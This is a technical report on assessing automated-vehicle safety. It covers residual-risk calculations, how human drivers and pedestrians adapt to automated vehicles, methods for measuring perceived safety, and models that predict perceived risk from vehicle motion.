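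The table shows this calculation for one million hours of driving. All the figures are invented. Severity is the average number of serious injuries per collision.

| Scene type | Encounters | Collision probability | Collisions | Severity | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A car merges from a ramp | 500,000 | 4 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
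| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 2,510,000 | | 5 | | 0.30 |

The pedestrian scene accounts for less than half a percent of the encounters but two thirds of the serious injuries. If pedestrians stepped out twice as often as estimated from the recordings, the total number of serious injuries would rise from 0.30 to 0.50.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls the risk in a single scenario microscopic and the average risk to society macroscopic. It also explains that developers cannot measure the macroscopic risk by test driving because higher levels of automation would require too much driving to be feasible. At the invented rate of 0.30 serious injuries per million hours, 100 cars driving day and night would take almost four years to cause one serious injury.

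### Replayed and simulated road users

The sum is only as accurate as its three inputs, and in mixed traffic all of them depend partly on how people respond to the vehicle. In one case study, de Gelder and colleagues based exposure on experienced human drivers following a set route. But *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that exposure always depends on the automated system. A vehicle that brakes early or leaves long gaps will meet different situations from a human driver on the same road.

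Many simulations fill the road with replayed recordings of traffic. The recorded road users move realistically, but they react to the original traffic, not to the vehicle being tested. Suppose a recorded car follows 12 m behind another at 15 m/s. If an automated vehicle replaces the leader and slows abruptly to 10 m/s, the replayed car hits it 2.4 s later, whereas a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make an unsafe manoeuvre look safe, which is a more dangerous error in an assessment. If the recorded driver slowed to let somebody else out, an automated vehicle that pulls out at the same moment passes the test, although a real driver might have had no reason to make room for it.

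*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) uses test cases in which two vehicles travel through each other, neither affected by the other's motion. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of checking how a formula scores different impacts, but it cannot show how often drivers would have avoided those impacts.

Simulated road users can react, but only as their model allows. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* notes that the simple driver models common in this research are known to misrepresent human behaviour. A vehicle that plans its moves with the same driver model that controls the simulated traffic will also predict that traffic far better than it could predict real traffic.

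Pedestrians are especially hard to model. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists behaviour from field studies that a model should reproduce. People are more likely to cross when an approaching vehicle will take longer to arrive, but some studies find that, for the same arrival time, they cross more often when the vehicle is faster. They are also more likely to cross when a vehicle stops further back. Some step out, change their minds and return to the kerb. In dense traffic, people may cross lane by lane instead of waiting for one gap across the whole road. A model in which pedestrians wait for a fixed gap and then walk at a steady speed reproduces none of this behaviour.

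### Two mental models of machine drivers

Liu (2024), in *Machines meet humans on the social road*, argues that predictions of safety benefits depend on which of two mental models the researcher holds. In Mental Model I, machines are superior drivers without human weaknesses, so replacing human drivers with them should make roads safer. Many simulation studies have predicted large benefits, but Liu argues that they often leave out or oversimplify the social interactions between people and machines.

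In Mental Model II, human and machine drivers are different and incompatible, so mixing them can have unexpected and sometimes harmful results. Liu finds initial support for this in surveys, simulator and test-track studies, road observations and crash analyses. The problems include drivers who are aggressive towards automated vehicles or exploit them, and drivers who pick up bad habits from them. Some drivers also find mixed traffic harder to handle and so take more risks.

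An invented example shows how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and machines that crash half as often replace half of those drivers. Under Mental Model I, the total falls to 50 + 25 = 75. If mixed traffic makes the remaining human drivers crash 20% more often, the total is 60 + 25 = 85, and the benefit shrinks from 25 crashes to 15. If they crashed 50% more often, there would be no benefit. Under Mental Model II, an assessor must therefore measure how other people's driving changes, although the model does not imply that automated vehicles make roads more dangerous overall.

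### How people follow, merge and cross

Most car-following experiments find that drivers leave somewhat shorter gaps behind automated vehicles, but the effect is small and inconsistent. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) separated the effects of the vehicle's appearance and driving style. In a simulator, 47 drivers followed a car that looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. In the fitted models, the standstill gap was about 1.5 m shorter when the lead car looked automated. The effect on time headway was not robust.

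In recordings from Waymo vehicles, drivers followed 2.23 s behind the automated vehicle and 2.38 s behind other cars. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed a recognisable automated car more closely and sceptics kept further back, so an average over the two groups could show no change. One of the few traffic simulations to include any driver adaptation used a gap of 2.4 s behind automated vehicles instead of 1.8 s, but a review of earlier work found no empirical evidence for that choice.

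Drivers' average behaviour can change without any driver adapting. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 drivers share a simulated motorway with varying numbers of automated trucks. As the trucks' share of traffic rose from 20% to 80%, the time drivers spent following at less than 1.5 s fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This was because they spent more time behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change. Drivers may have kept longer gaps behind the trucks because of their size rather than their automation.

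*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-controlled comparison for merging and overtaking, a field test with 18 drivers. The same professional drove the same car throughout, but in some runs it carried a fake laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker. When the car looked automated, participants pulled in closer after overtaking it and indicated that they would accept smaller gaps to pull out in front of it. For safety, they did not actually pull out, but lowered a hand at the last moment they would have found acceptable.

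*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles on real roads with 3,172 ahead of other cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of Waymo vehicles and 9.57 m ahead of the others, and the difference remained among events at similar speeds. But cut-ins with a gap of less than 5 m were rarer ahead of Waymo vehicles (9.1%) than ahead of the others (14.4%).

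The total risk depends heavily on which gaps in that distribution lead to collisions. Risk is about 31% higher ahead of a Waymo vehicle if all cut-ins under 10 m are equally dangerous and the rest are harmless, but about 37% lower if only those under 5 m are dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues also treat the higher relative speed of the cars cutting in as a danger, but a car that is ahead and faster is pulling away. They acknowledge that some of the difference in gaps could arise because Waymo vehicles leave more room.

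Results for turning and crossing at junctions are mixed. In TRL's *GATEway Project*, a British simulator trial, drivers pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, but the type of vehicle they pulled out in front of made no significant difference. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, found that drivers accepted larger gaps when the automated vehicles were recognisable and drove aggressively. People seem to respond to how they expect the vehicle to behave, so they may take risks around a cautious vehicle that they would not take around an assertive one.

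Drivers' reactions also depend on their driving style. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), 36 drivers met automated vehicles that drove defensively. As the vehicles' share of traffic rose, aggressive drivers took more advantage of them when turning left and changing lanes, moderate drivers did so only when changing lanes, and defensive drivers did not change their behavior.

Much of the evidence on pedestrians comes from what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do at the kerb. *Wait or cross* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people said they were more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and rated the risk lower. In a Chinese video-based survey of 589 people, those who trusted the vehicles more were more willing to cross.

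Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, found that simulations underestimated delays on a minor road by up to 75% when they left out how human drivers adapt their behavior. This figure is for delay rather than crashes, but the gaps drivers accept at a junction affect both.

### A merging experiment with real drivers

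*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, by Federico Scarì, Olger Siebinga and Arkady Zgonnikov, proposes that developers judge a vehicle in four domains. Interaction effect covers trust, comfort and how safe the other driver feels. Interaction perception covers whether the other driver finds the vehicle's behaviour predictable and appropriate. Interaction effort covers the work of dealing with the vehicle. Interaction ability covers the vehicle's own performance, such as whether it merges successfully.

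They tested this with 20 drivers in ten pairs, using one measure from each domain. The two drivers in a pair wore virtual-reality headsets and drove on a single-lane road with a merging lane and an 80 km/h speed limit. Cruise control brought both cars to the merge at set speeds and positions, and then the drivers took over. Each participant drove ten practice runs and 40 test runs in random order, with half the test runs on the main road and half on the ramp. In each position, they met the other participant as often as an automated car.

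The participants believed they were driving only against each other. The automated cars were green and grey and the human-driven ones yellow and blue, but nobody told the participants what the colours meant. The automated cars all used one controller, adapted from a well-known design that predicts how a human driver will respond to each possible move and picks the move with the best expected result. The researchers gave it a more realistic model of the car's motion and retuned it for merging.

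Throughout each run, participants pressed two buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and a display at the wheel's centre showed their current rating. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at the other car, as a sign of workload. After the runs, they answered questions about the cars of each colour.

Each condition had 200 runs. On the main road, participants had two collisions with human drivers and five with the automated car. On the ramp, they had one with human drivers and six with the automated car. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car in both positions. When the merging car crossed the lane marking, they reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, if the other car was automated.

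Of the 20 participants, 13 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Seven of the 13 became more cautious, and five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. These participants therefore began adapting to the automated cars within a single session, without knowing that any of the cars were automated.

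Scarì and colleagues conclude that the usual performance measures would have made the controller look comparable to a human driver and hidden its effect on other people. They are right about workload, but collisions were more common with the automated car, so participants' lower safety ratings may have reflected a real increase in risk. The experiment was too small to tell. It would have needed about 760 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 1% to 3%.

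The researchers also left runs that ended in a collision out of their analysis of feelings and workload, because they wanted to study typical merges. This removed the runs with the highest measured risk. They did not report how close the successful merges came to a collision, so readers can't check whether the drivers who felt unsafe had less room.

Most participants were students or researchers at a technical university and already knew about automated driving. The simulated cars had no mirrors, the headsets were tiring, and network delays may have shifted the cars' positions slightly. The questionnaire mentioned colours, which may have prompted some participants to recall differences. The results apply only to one controller in one manoeuvre.

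### Recording risk and feelings in the same runs

A better experiment would keep this one's strengths, including real drivers on both sides, a human-driven comparison and identical starting conditions. It would also log every road user's position and speed on the same clock as the safety signal, so the assessor could compute surrogate measures for each moment and compare them with what the person reported. Because people take time to notice a danger and press a button, the experiment would need a few staged events, such as sudden braking at a known moment, to show how far to shift the signal to correct for the delay.

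The analysis should keep every run, including those with collisions. Passengers should give ratings in the same runs as the people outside the automated vehicle. A computed comfort score cannot replace these ratings. For example, *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Font and colleagues, 2025) describes comfort as including passengers' confidence in the system, but its comfort formula uses only jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

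To find out what people are reacting to, the assessor can vary the vehicle's appearance separately from its driving style, as Reddy and colleagues did, and tell only some participants that it is automated. Repeating the session after days or weeks would show whether participants become less cautious or start to exploit the vehicle. The sample should include aggressive and defensive drivers, and the analysis should compare each person's behavior across test conditions. In the truck experiment by Chen and colleagues, differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main results.

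Simulators are more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring absolute values. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that people in virtual-reality headsets judge distances to be about three quarters of their true length. A 12 m gap would then look like 9 m, which could make people feel less safe without changing the measured risk. Repeating some runs on a track, with wide safety margins, would help reveal such a bias.

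The gaps and reactions from these runs can replace the assumptions in the simulated drivers. In the invented example above, if tight cut-ins made up 2% of all cut-ins instead of 1%, they would cause 0.08 serious injuries per million hours instead of 0.04, and the total would rise from 0.30 to 0.34.

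## Measuring how safe people feel

Assessors have to ask people how safe they felt, or infer this from their physical responses and behavior, because a vehicle's log cannot show it. Every method has a bias.

| Instrument | What it captures | Cost | Main bias | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after a ride | Overall judgement and the reasons for it | Low | Striking moments dominate memory, and some people try to please | In every study, to compare whole rides |
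| 0 to 10 rating per event | The worst moment of the event | Low, but it interrupts the ride | Hides how long the feeling lasted | To compare many events or software versions |
| Slider, knob or pressure handset | Onset, peak and recovery | Moderate, as people need training and must pay attention | Late or forgotten responses | In simulators, on test tracks and with passengers whose hands are free |
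| Pupil size, heart rate, skin conductance | Bodily arousal | High, with sensors to fit and data often lost | Effort and other causes produce the same signal | As a supplement, averaged over a group |
| Facial expression | Visible emotion | A cheap camera, but laborious analysis | Most faces stay neutral | Not as a measure of feeling safe |
| Braking or taking over | Risk that a person will not tolerate | Low, if the vehicle logs it | Misses mild fear, and people brake for other reasons | With supervising drivers |

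*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* recommends combining a questionnaire after the interaction with a signal recorded during it. In the simulator dataset *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a console prompted participants to rate their trust from 1 to 10 while the car kept driving, and they also reported discomfort on a continuous scale from 0 to 100.

### Questionnaires, event ratings and handsets

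A questionnaire can cover several aspects of feeling safe. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study, used four seven-point scales: anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, unsafe to safe, and timid to confident.

A single statement is quicker to rate, but the score is harder to interpret. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers score the statement "I felt safe in the automated vehicle during the driving task" from 1 to 10 after drives of about 100 seconds. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcycle and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. Each score therefore covered both a near-collision and a minute or more of routine driving.

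Interviews help explain a score. The passenger interview questions in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) cover any close call, including what triggered it, whether the system gave a warning, how the passenger reacted and whether their opinion of robotaxis changed.

Rating each event separately avoids mixing good and bad moments. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) had 25 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car through 20 motorway events in which another vehicle braked hard, usually after cutting in. Participants pressed a sensor on the steering wheel harder the less safe they felt, and after each event they rated aloud how dangerous it had been. The average peak pressure and the average spoken rating correlated at 0.983 across events. A spoken rating is therefore probably enough if an assessor only needs to know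 how unsafe people felt, on average, at the worst moment of each event.

Continuous ratings were much less reliable on real roads. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) attached a similar sensor to the thumbs of 30 drivers in the Netherlands. Fifteen said they sometimes forgot to press it, 15 sometimes pressed late and five pressed it by accident. Only eight had no difficulty. An unpressed sensor is therefore weak evidence that a driver felt safe, though passengers may do better because they don't have to drive or supervise the automation.

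A handset can still give consistent results when people have nothing else to do. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026), 28 people took the same simulated city ride twice, a year apart, and pressed a lever whenever they felt discomfort. The rank correlation between people's average scores on the two rides was 0.71. Seven people never pressed the lever on the first ride, and four of them didn't press it a year later either. They may have been comfortable throughout or may have needed a stronger reason to press, and the lever data alone can't show which.

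### Physiology and behaviour

Physiological signals do not depend on people remembering to respond, but they are hard to link to a particular feeling. *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* favours skin conductance over heart rate because only one branch of the nervous system controls the sweat glands. But workload and motion sickness can also raise skin conductance.

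In the 2022 simulator study by He and colleagues, average pupil size closely followed average perceived risk in the most critical events. But across 397 individual events, the correlation between pupil dilation and peak perceived risk was only 0.03. Heart rate rose after events, but it did not reliably rise more after dangerous ones. The skin sensor produced usable data for only two participants.

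On the road, skin conductance gave the clearest response, but it distinguished fewer than half of the risk events from ordinary driving. Stapel and colleagues also trained a neural network on skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. It correctly identified 59% of risk events and 64% of uneventful periods, compared with 50% of each by guessing. That is too inaccurate for an assessor to decide whether a particular manoeuvre had frightened someone.

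Experiments in real vehicles can at least expose passengers to real surprises. In *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events*, passengers on a closed track encountered dummies of deer and people. They blinked less during these events, which may reflect attention as much as fear.

Braking is easier to record, but it captures only strong reactions. In the simulator study, seven of the 25 participants braked at least once, and they reported higher perceived risk than the others in most types of event. The other 18 never braked, although in some events a vehicle merged 5 m ahead and then braked at 8 m/s².

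People also brake or steer for reasons other than fear. In the on-road study, strong braking on a winding road rose from 44 to 69 times an hour with automation, because drivers used the brake to switch the system off before roundabouts. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers were told to intervene whenever the system behaved unsafely, so those who steered away from the motorcycle were following instructions.

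### Facial expression

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* tested whether a camera could replace ratings. Thirty-two people sat in a moving simulator that reproduced a real drive along a straight road, round a right-hand bend and up to a stop sign. The car drove either calmly or dynamically, and a pedestrian either crossed at the sign or did not. Participants experienced each of the four combinations twice, using a knob to rate their comfort during the drive from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

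The knob ratings showed that the drives did make people uncomfortable. The pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort when the car drove in the dynamic style, but made no significant difference in the calm style. Apart from waiting longer at the sign, the car moved the same way with or without the pedestrian, so the extra discomfort probably came from the thought of what would happen if the car failed to stop.

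The researchers analysed facial expressions only in the most uncomfortable combination, dynamic driving with a pedestrian. Of the 24 people with usable data, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised, but fear was never the dominant expression.

| Expression | Share of the software's total confidence scores |
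|---|---|
| Neutral | 92.0% |
| Happy | 3.1% |
| Sad | 2.3% |
| Disgusted | 0.9% |
| Surprised | 0.8% |
| Angry | 0.8% |
| Afraid | 0.2% |

The software is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise. But even if every score for sadness or surprise had been fear, fear's share would have been only about 3%. The researchers also compared the recordings with the knob ratings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed.

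Participants knew they were in a simulator, which may have made fear less likely, and eye-tracking glasses hid part of some faces. Only one of the nine reacted as strongly the second time, though the knob ratings stayed fairly consistent. An assessor should not treat a calm or smiling face as evidence that a passenger feels safe.

Skin conductance distinguished the two driving styles, but it was a poor substitute for the knob ratings. A model using only skin conductance predicted the ratings in new data with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 for a model using only the car's acceleration. Combining the two measures did not reduce the error.

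### Inferring a time course from clip ratings

Handsets record how a feeling changes over time, but only for small groups. Online ratings can reach thousands of people, but usually give one number per clip. In their 2025 motorway study, He and colleagues tried to combine these advantages.

The researchers simulated 105 events of four types: a car ahead braking hard, a car merging in front and then braking hard, a neighbouring car moving sideways towards the automated vehicle, and the automated vehicle merging into traffic. They varied the gaps, speeds and braking, and cut each event into five or six six-second clips. Each participant watched 16 events and rated the most dangerous moment of every clip from 0 to 10.

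Of the 2,341 people who started, 2,164 finished at a plausible speed. Screening left 141,628 of their 181,776 possible ratings. The researchers dropped a person's ratings for an event if these correlated at less than 0.3 with the average pattern. This removes careless responses, but it can also remove ratings from people who really did feel the danger at a different time. The remaining ratings therefore make people look more alike than they are.

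To turn clip ratings into a continuous curve, the researchers assumed that each manoeuvre produces a hump of perceived risk that rises quickly and fades slowly:

k(t) ∝ t^(α−1) × e^(−t/β)

Here t is the time since the manoeuvre began, and α and β set the shape. With invented values of α = 3 and β = 1 s, the feeling peaks at t = 2 s and falls to 16% of its peak by t = 6 s. The real shapes came from the pressure traces in the 2022 simulator study.

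The script of each event fixed when the humps started, for example when the neighbouring car appeared, changed lane or braked. The only unknowns were the heights of the humps and the level before and after them. For each person and event, a program adjusted these until the highest point of the curve within each clip was close to the person's rating:

rating of a clip ≈ highest value of r(t) during the clip

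where r(t) is the inferred perceived risk. If someone rated the braking clip 6, the program raised the braking hump until the curve reached about 6 in that clip. Where humps overlapped, the model in most event types followed the higher one instead of adding them together.

The researchers checked the method against nine events from the 25-person simulator study, none of which they had used to set the shapes. They divided each 18-second pressure trace into three parts, kept only each part's highest value and the trace's first and last values, and reconstructed the rest. The reconstructed curves differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.29 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The mean rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the moments had the same order of risk in both curves. The agreement was statistically significant in eight events, and in the ninth, perceived risk hardly changed.

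This is good evidence that the method works for a car that merges and then brakes, the only event type checked. However, the same 25 people supplied the data for both setting and testing the curve shapes, and the online participants never reported how they felt at the start and end of an event. The curves for the other three event types are less certain.

Pupil size changed about 0.4 s before the inferred risk did, and heart rate about 2.5 s after, so an assessor comparing these signals with ratings has to allow for the differences in timing.

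### Why the same peak can hide a different total

The total perceived risk in a clip is the area under the curve, and dividing it by the clip's length gives the average:

total = ∫ r(t) dt

average = total / length

Two clips from the hard-braking events show why the peak is not enough. Each lasts six seconds.

| Clip | Peak | Average | Total (points × seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car closely | 5.41 | 5.41 | 32.5 |
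| The car ahead brakes | 5.11 | 2.78 | 16.7 |

The peaks are nearly the same, but the total for close following is almost twice as high because the unease lasts for the whole clip. Among clips rated about 4, the median average also differed by event type, at 3.30 when a neighbouring car moved sideways and 1.97 when a car merged and braked. A developer who reduced only the peaks could leave passengers mildly frightened for much of a trip.

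Nobody reported these totals, however. They depend on the assumed shape of the humps, so they can be wrong even when the peak is right. He and colleagues describe the result as consistent with duration neglect, the tendency to ignore how long an experience lasted. But they had told participants to rate the most dangerous moment, so the ratings would have left out duration anyway. The study also didn't test whether passengers mind a long period of unease more than a short fright.

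### Rising and falling perceived risk

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the inferred curve from the vehicles' movements, and calculated how much each input contributed to the prediction at each moment. They sorted the inputs into two groups. Conflict cues, such as relative speed, acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash, show how urgently the vehicle has to act. Stability cues, such as the gap and the vehicle's speed, show how much margin it has.

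Conflict cues mattered more while perceived risk was rising. At a medium level of risk, they accounted for 58% of the prediction when risk was rising and 43% when it was steady. At a high level, they accounted for 59% and 40%. Stability cues regained importance while risk was falling, and their share was typically about 10 percentage points higher than in the rising phase of the same event. The network's predictions depended only slightly more on a single cue when risk was high.

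These shares describe the network's calculations and are not direct evidence of what people paid attention to. Part of the pattern may also come from the method, because the model starts its humps when another car brakes or changes lane, which is also when relative speed and acceleration change most. The result is still a reason to keep recording after a manoeuvre ends, since a passenger may not relax until the gap has opened again.

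### Whom to ask, and in what setting

Questions written for passengers can miss what worries people outside the vehicle. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), on pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, reports concerns about whether the vehicles react to sudden movements, who has right of way, and how quiet the vehicles are. Passengers have little reason to think about how quiet the vehicle is. An assessor therefore needs separate samples of passengers, supervising drivers, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which national opinion surveys cannot replace. The questionnaires can share a few core questions, as in *eHMI for All*, so that the assessor can compare the groups' answers.

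The one direct test of seat position found no significant effect on perceived risk, though sitting away from the controls could make a passenger feel more helpless. In *Take a Seat!*, Stange, Helweg and Vollrath (2022) had 30 people ride in a stationary simulator towards a junction where a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing. They sat in the driver's seat for some runs and the passenger seat for others. Their average risk ratings on an 8-point scale were 2.2 and 2.3, and the published statistics suggest that any true difference was probably less than half a point. But the result may not hold for people with no control over the vehicle, because participants in both seats started the braking themselves by pressing a button.

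Experience and attitudes also affect ratings. In the 2022 simulator study, perceived risk fell by about 0.4 points out of 10 for every additional ten years that participants had held a licence. In the on-road study, prior use of automation made no significant difference. Beggiato and colleagues found that people who initially trusted automated vehicles more reported less discomfort, although only two of the four correlations were statistically significant. A sample of young engineers could therefore rate the same ride differently from a sample of older new users.

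The test setting can shift all the ratings. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), people rated encounters with automated factory vehicles as 0.7 points less safe in virtual reality than in real life, on a 5-point scale. The gap was largest for the calmest driving, with a median of 3 in virtual reality and 4 in reality. The gap may be different for road vehicles. Video removes the physical sensation of braking, so He and colleagues advise against treating their ratings as absolute levels for real services. Video is suitable for ranking many events, but measuring how safe passengers feel requires real rides.

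### A measurement protocol

The sample size depends on the smallest difference that would change a decision. If everyone rates both versions of a vehicle, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = 7.85 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. If s is 2 points on a 0 to 10 scale, detecting a 1-point difference takes 32 people and a half-point difference takes 126. Comparing two separate groups, such as passengers and cyclists, takes about 63 people in each group to detect 1 point if ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2. A pilot study should replace these assumed values.

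An assessor could then proceed as follows.

1. Recruit each group of road users separately, and record age, gender, driving experience, experience with automation and initial trust before the first ride.
2. Choose events that range from harmless to critical, including some with a brief danger and some with a long one, such as close following. Include human-driven versions for comparison.
3. Train people on the instrument. In the 2022 simulator study, participants practised by matching numbers that the experimenter called out. Anyone who never responds later should get a follow-up question about whether they felt safe throughout.
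4. Use a handset or knob in simulators and on test tracks. On public roads, ask supervising drivers for a spoken 0 to 10 rating after each event, and give handsets only to passengers.
5. Finish each ride with a short questionnaire that has separate items for safety, trust and comfort, and ask what caused any bad moment.
6. Present every event at least twice in random order, and invite people back after several weeks. Report the first encounter separately, because it is closest to what a new passenger or pedestrian experiences. In the simulator study, trust rose by about 0.4 points on the second encounter even within a single session.
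7. Repeat some of the events in a real vehicle with the same people.
8. Report the peak, the average and the time people took to recover, along with the spread between people. State how many ratings the screening removed, and repeat the analysis with them included.

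## Predicting perceived risk from vehicle motion

An assessor can ask a few thousand people about a few hundred events, but a simulation may contain many thousands of scenes. Collecting 32 ratings for each of 10,000 scenes would take 20,000 participants if each rated 16 scenes. The vehicle would move differently under the next software version, so the assessor would need another 20,000. A model that predicts perceived risk from positions and speeds can score every scene. It can also run inside a moving vehicle, where planning software needs a new estimate several times a second.

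In the paper that introduced potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD), He and colleagues compare it with three earlier models. All four estimate the risk an average driver would perceive, but they use different information.

| Model | Position of the other vehicle | Closing speed | Braking of the other vehicle | Own speed | Uncertainty about what happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | ahead only | no | yes | no | no |
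| Driving risk field | ahead and to the side | no | no | yes | no |
| Probabilistic risk field | ahead and to the side | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| PCAD | ahead and to the side | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### The regression model

The regression came from the 25-person simulator study of merging and braking. It predicts the rating from 0 to 10 that a person gives after an event:

R = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(gap) − 0.038 × Y − 0.201 × B + 0.470 × G

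Here gap is the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead in metres, ln is the natural logarithm, and Y is the number of years the person has held a driving licence. G is 1 for women and 0 for men. B is the merging vehicle's acceleration in m/s² when it brakes hardest. This value is negative, so with the minus sign in front of B, harder braking gives a higher rating.

For a man with ten years' licence and a vehicle ahead that brakes at −8 m/s², the model gives

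gap of 10 m: 9.384 − 5.694 − 0.380 + 1.608 = 4.9

gap of 5 m: 9.384 − 3.980 − 0.380 + 1.608 = 6.6

A woman with the same experience would score 5.4 and 7.1. An analyst who entered the braking as +8 would get 1.7 and 3.4 for the man and wrongly conclude that hard braking reassures people.

Because of the logarithm, halving the gap adds 1.7 points to perceived risk, whether the gap shrinks from 20 m to 10 m or from 10 m to 5 m. Increasing the braking from −2 to −8 m/s² adds 1.2 points. To track perceived risk over time, He and colleagues replace the smallest gap and strongest braking with their values at each moment, drop the personal terms and refit the coefficients.

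The model is easy to check by hand, but it applies to few situations. Its data support it only for gaps under 33 m and braking between −2 and −8 m/s², which excludes steady following. It does not account for a vehicle in the next lane until that vehicle has moved across. It also includes no speeds, so it would give a 10 m gap the same rating in a slow queue as on a motorway.

### The driving risk field

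The driving risk field spreads the driver's sense of danger over the road ahead like a tongue that is highest near the car. The model multiplies the height at each point by the cost of hitting whatever is there, then adds up the results:

R = Σ p(x, y) × C(x, y)

p(x, y) = h × e^(−y² / 2σ²)

h = s × (x − v × t_la)²

σ = m × x + c

Here x is the distance ahead, y is the distance to the side, and C is the cost of a collision at that point, or zero if the road there is empty. The height h falls with distance at steepness s and reaches zero at v × t_la, the distance the car covers at speed v in the look-ahead time t_la. The width σ starts at c beside the car and grows at rate m.

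*A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021) uses a risk field with s = 0.04, t_la = 3 s, m = 0.0055 and c = 0.75 m. At 30 m/s, the field reaches 90 m ahead of the car. Its height straight ahead is 243 at 12 m and 81 at 45 m. At 1.5 m to the side, the height is 18% of the straight-ahead value at 12 m and 32% at 45 m, because the field widens with distance. The field also bends and widens when the car steers.

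The field gives a high score for the two cars 12 m apart in one lane even when their speeds are equal, so it detects tailgating that time to collision (TTC) does not detect. But the score stays the same if the leader slows from 30 to 22 m/s, because the formula does not include the leader's speed.

Of the four models, this is the only one for which these sources give evidence from a real car. Kolekar and colleagues had eight professional Nissan test drivers, all men, ride 12 automated laps of a test track and say aloud what they thought of the driving. The drivers could not hold a rating device because safety rules required them to be able to take over at any time. The researchers marked a stretch of track as risky if the driver expressed a sense of risk there or took over. In the model, they weighted leaving the road at 500 and hitting a parked van at 5,000, values they had worked out from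 manually driven laps.

The risk estimate explained 98% of the variation in perceived risk on the curves and 59% beside the van, which stood outside the lane. This is encouraging for curves, where the danger comes from the edge of the road, but it is weak evidence about moving traffic. The participants were also professional test drivers, who may be slower to worry than the public.

### The probabilistic risk field

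The probabilistic risk field began as an estimate of actual collision risk. He and colleagues adapted it to perception by assuming that drivers expect other vehicles to keep their present acceleration, give or take some random variation. For a moving vehicle, the risk is a crash energy multiplied by a probability:

R = ½ × M_s × β² × Δv² × P

β = M_n / (M_s + M_n)

M_s is the mass of the driver's own vehicle, M_n is the mass of the neighbouring one, and Δv is their relative speed at the predicted moment of collision. To find P, the model calculates what acceleration would bring the two vehicles together after τ seconds:

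a = (Δx − Δv_0 × τ) / ½τ²

where Δx is the present distance and Δv_0 the present closing speed. It does the same for sideways movement, and reads the probability of both accelerations from bell curves centred on the vehicle's current acceleration. It then sums over all the accelerations that would make the vehicles overlap, tries τ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 s, and keeps the highest probability.

If the two cars are 12 m apart at equal speeds, a collision after 1 s would require the leader to brake at 24 m/s², which is impossible, but a collision after 3 s would require only 2.7 m/s², which is ordinary braking. In the second case, the cars would collide at a relative speed of 8 m/s, and the energy term for two 1,500 kg cars would be 12,000 joules. If the driver put the probability of this collision at 0.1, the perceived risk would be 1,200 joules.

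For a stationary object, the model replaces the probability with a simple decay:

R = ½ × k × M_s × Δv² × max(e^(−r/D), 0.001)

where r is the distance to the object, D sets how quickly the risk fades, and k scales the energy and equals 1 for something immovable. The probability never falls below 0.001, so the model always reports some risk from an object that the car is approaching.

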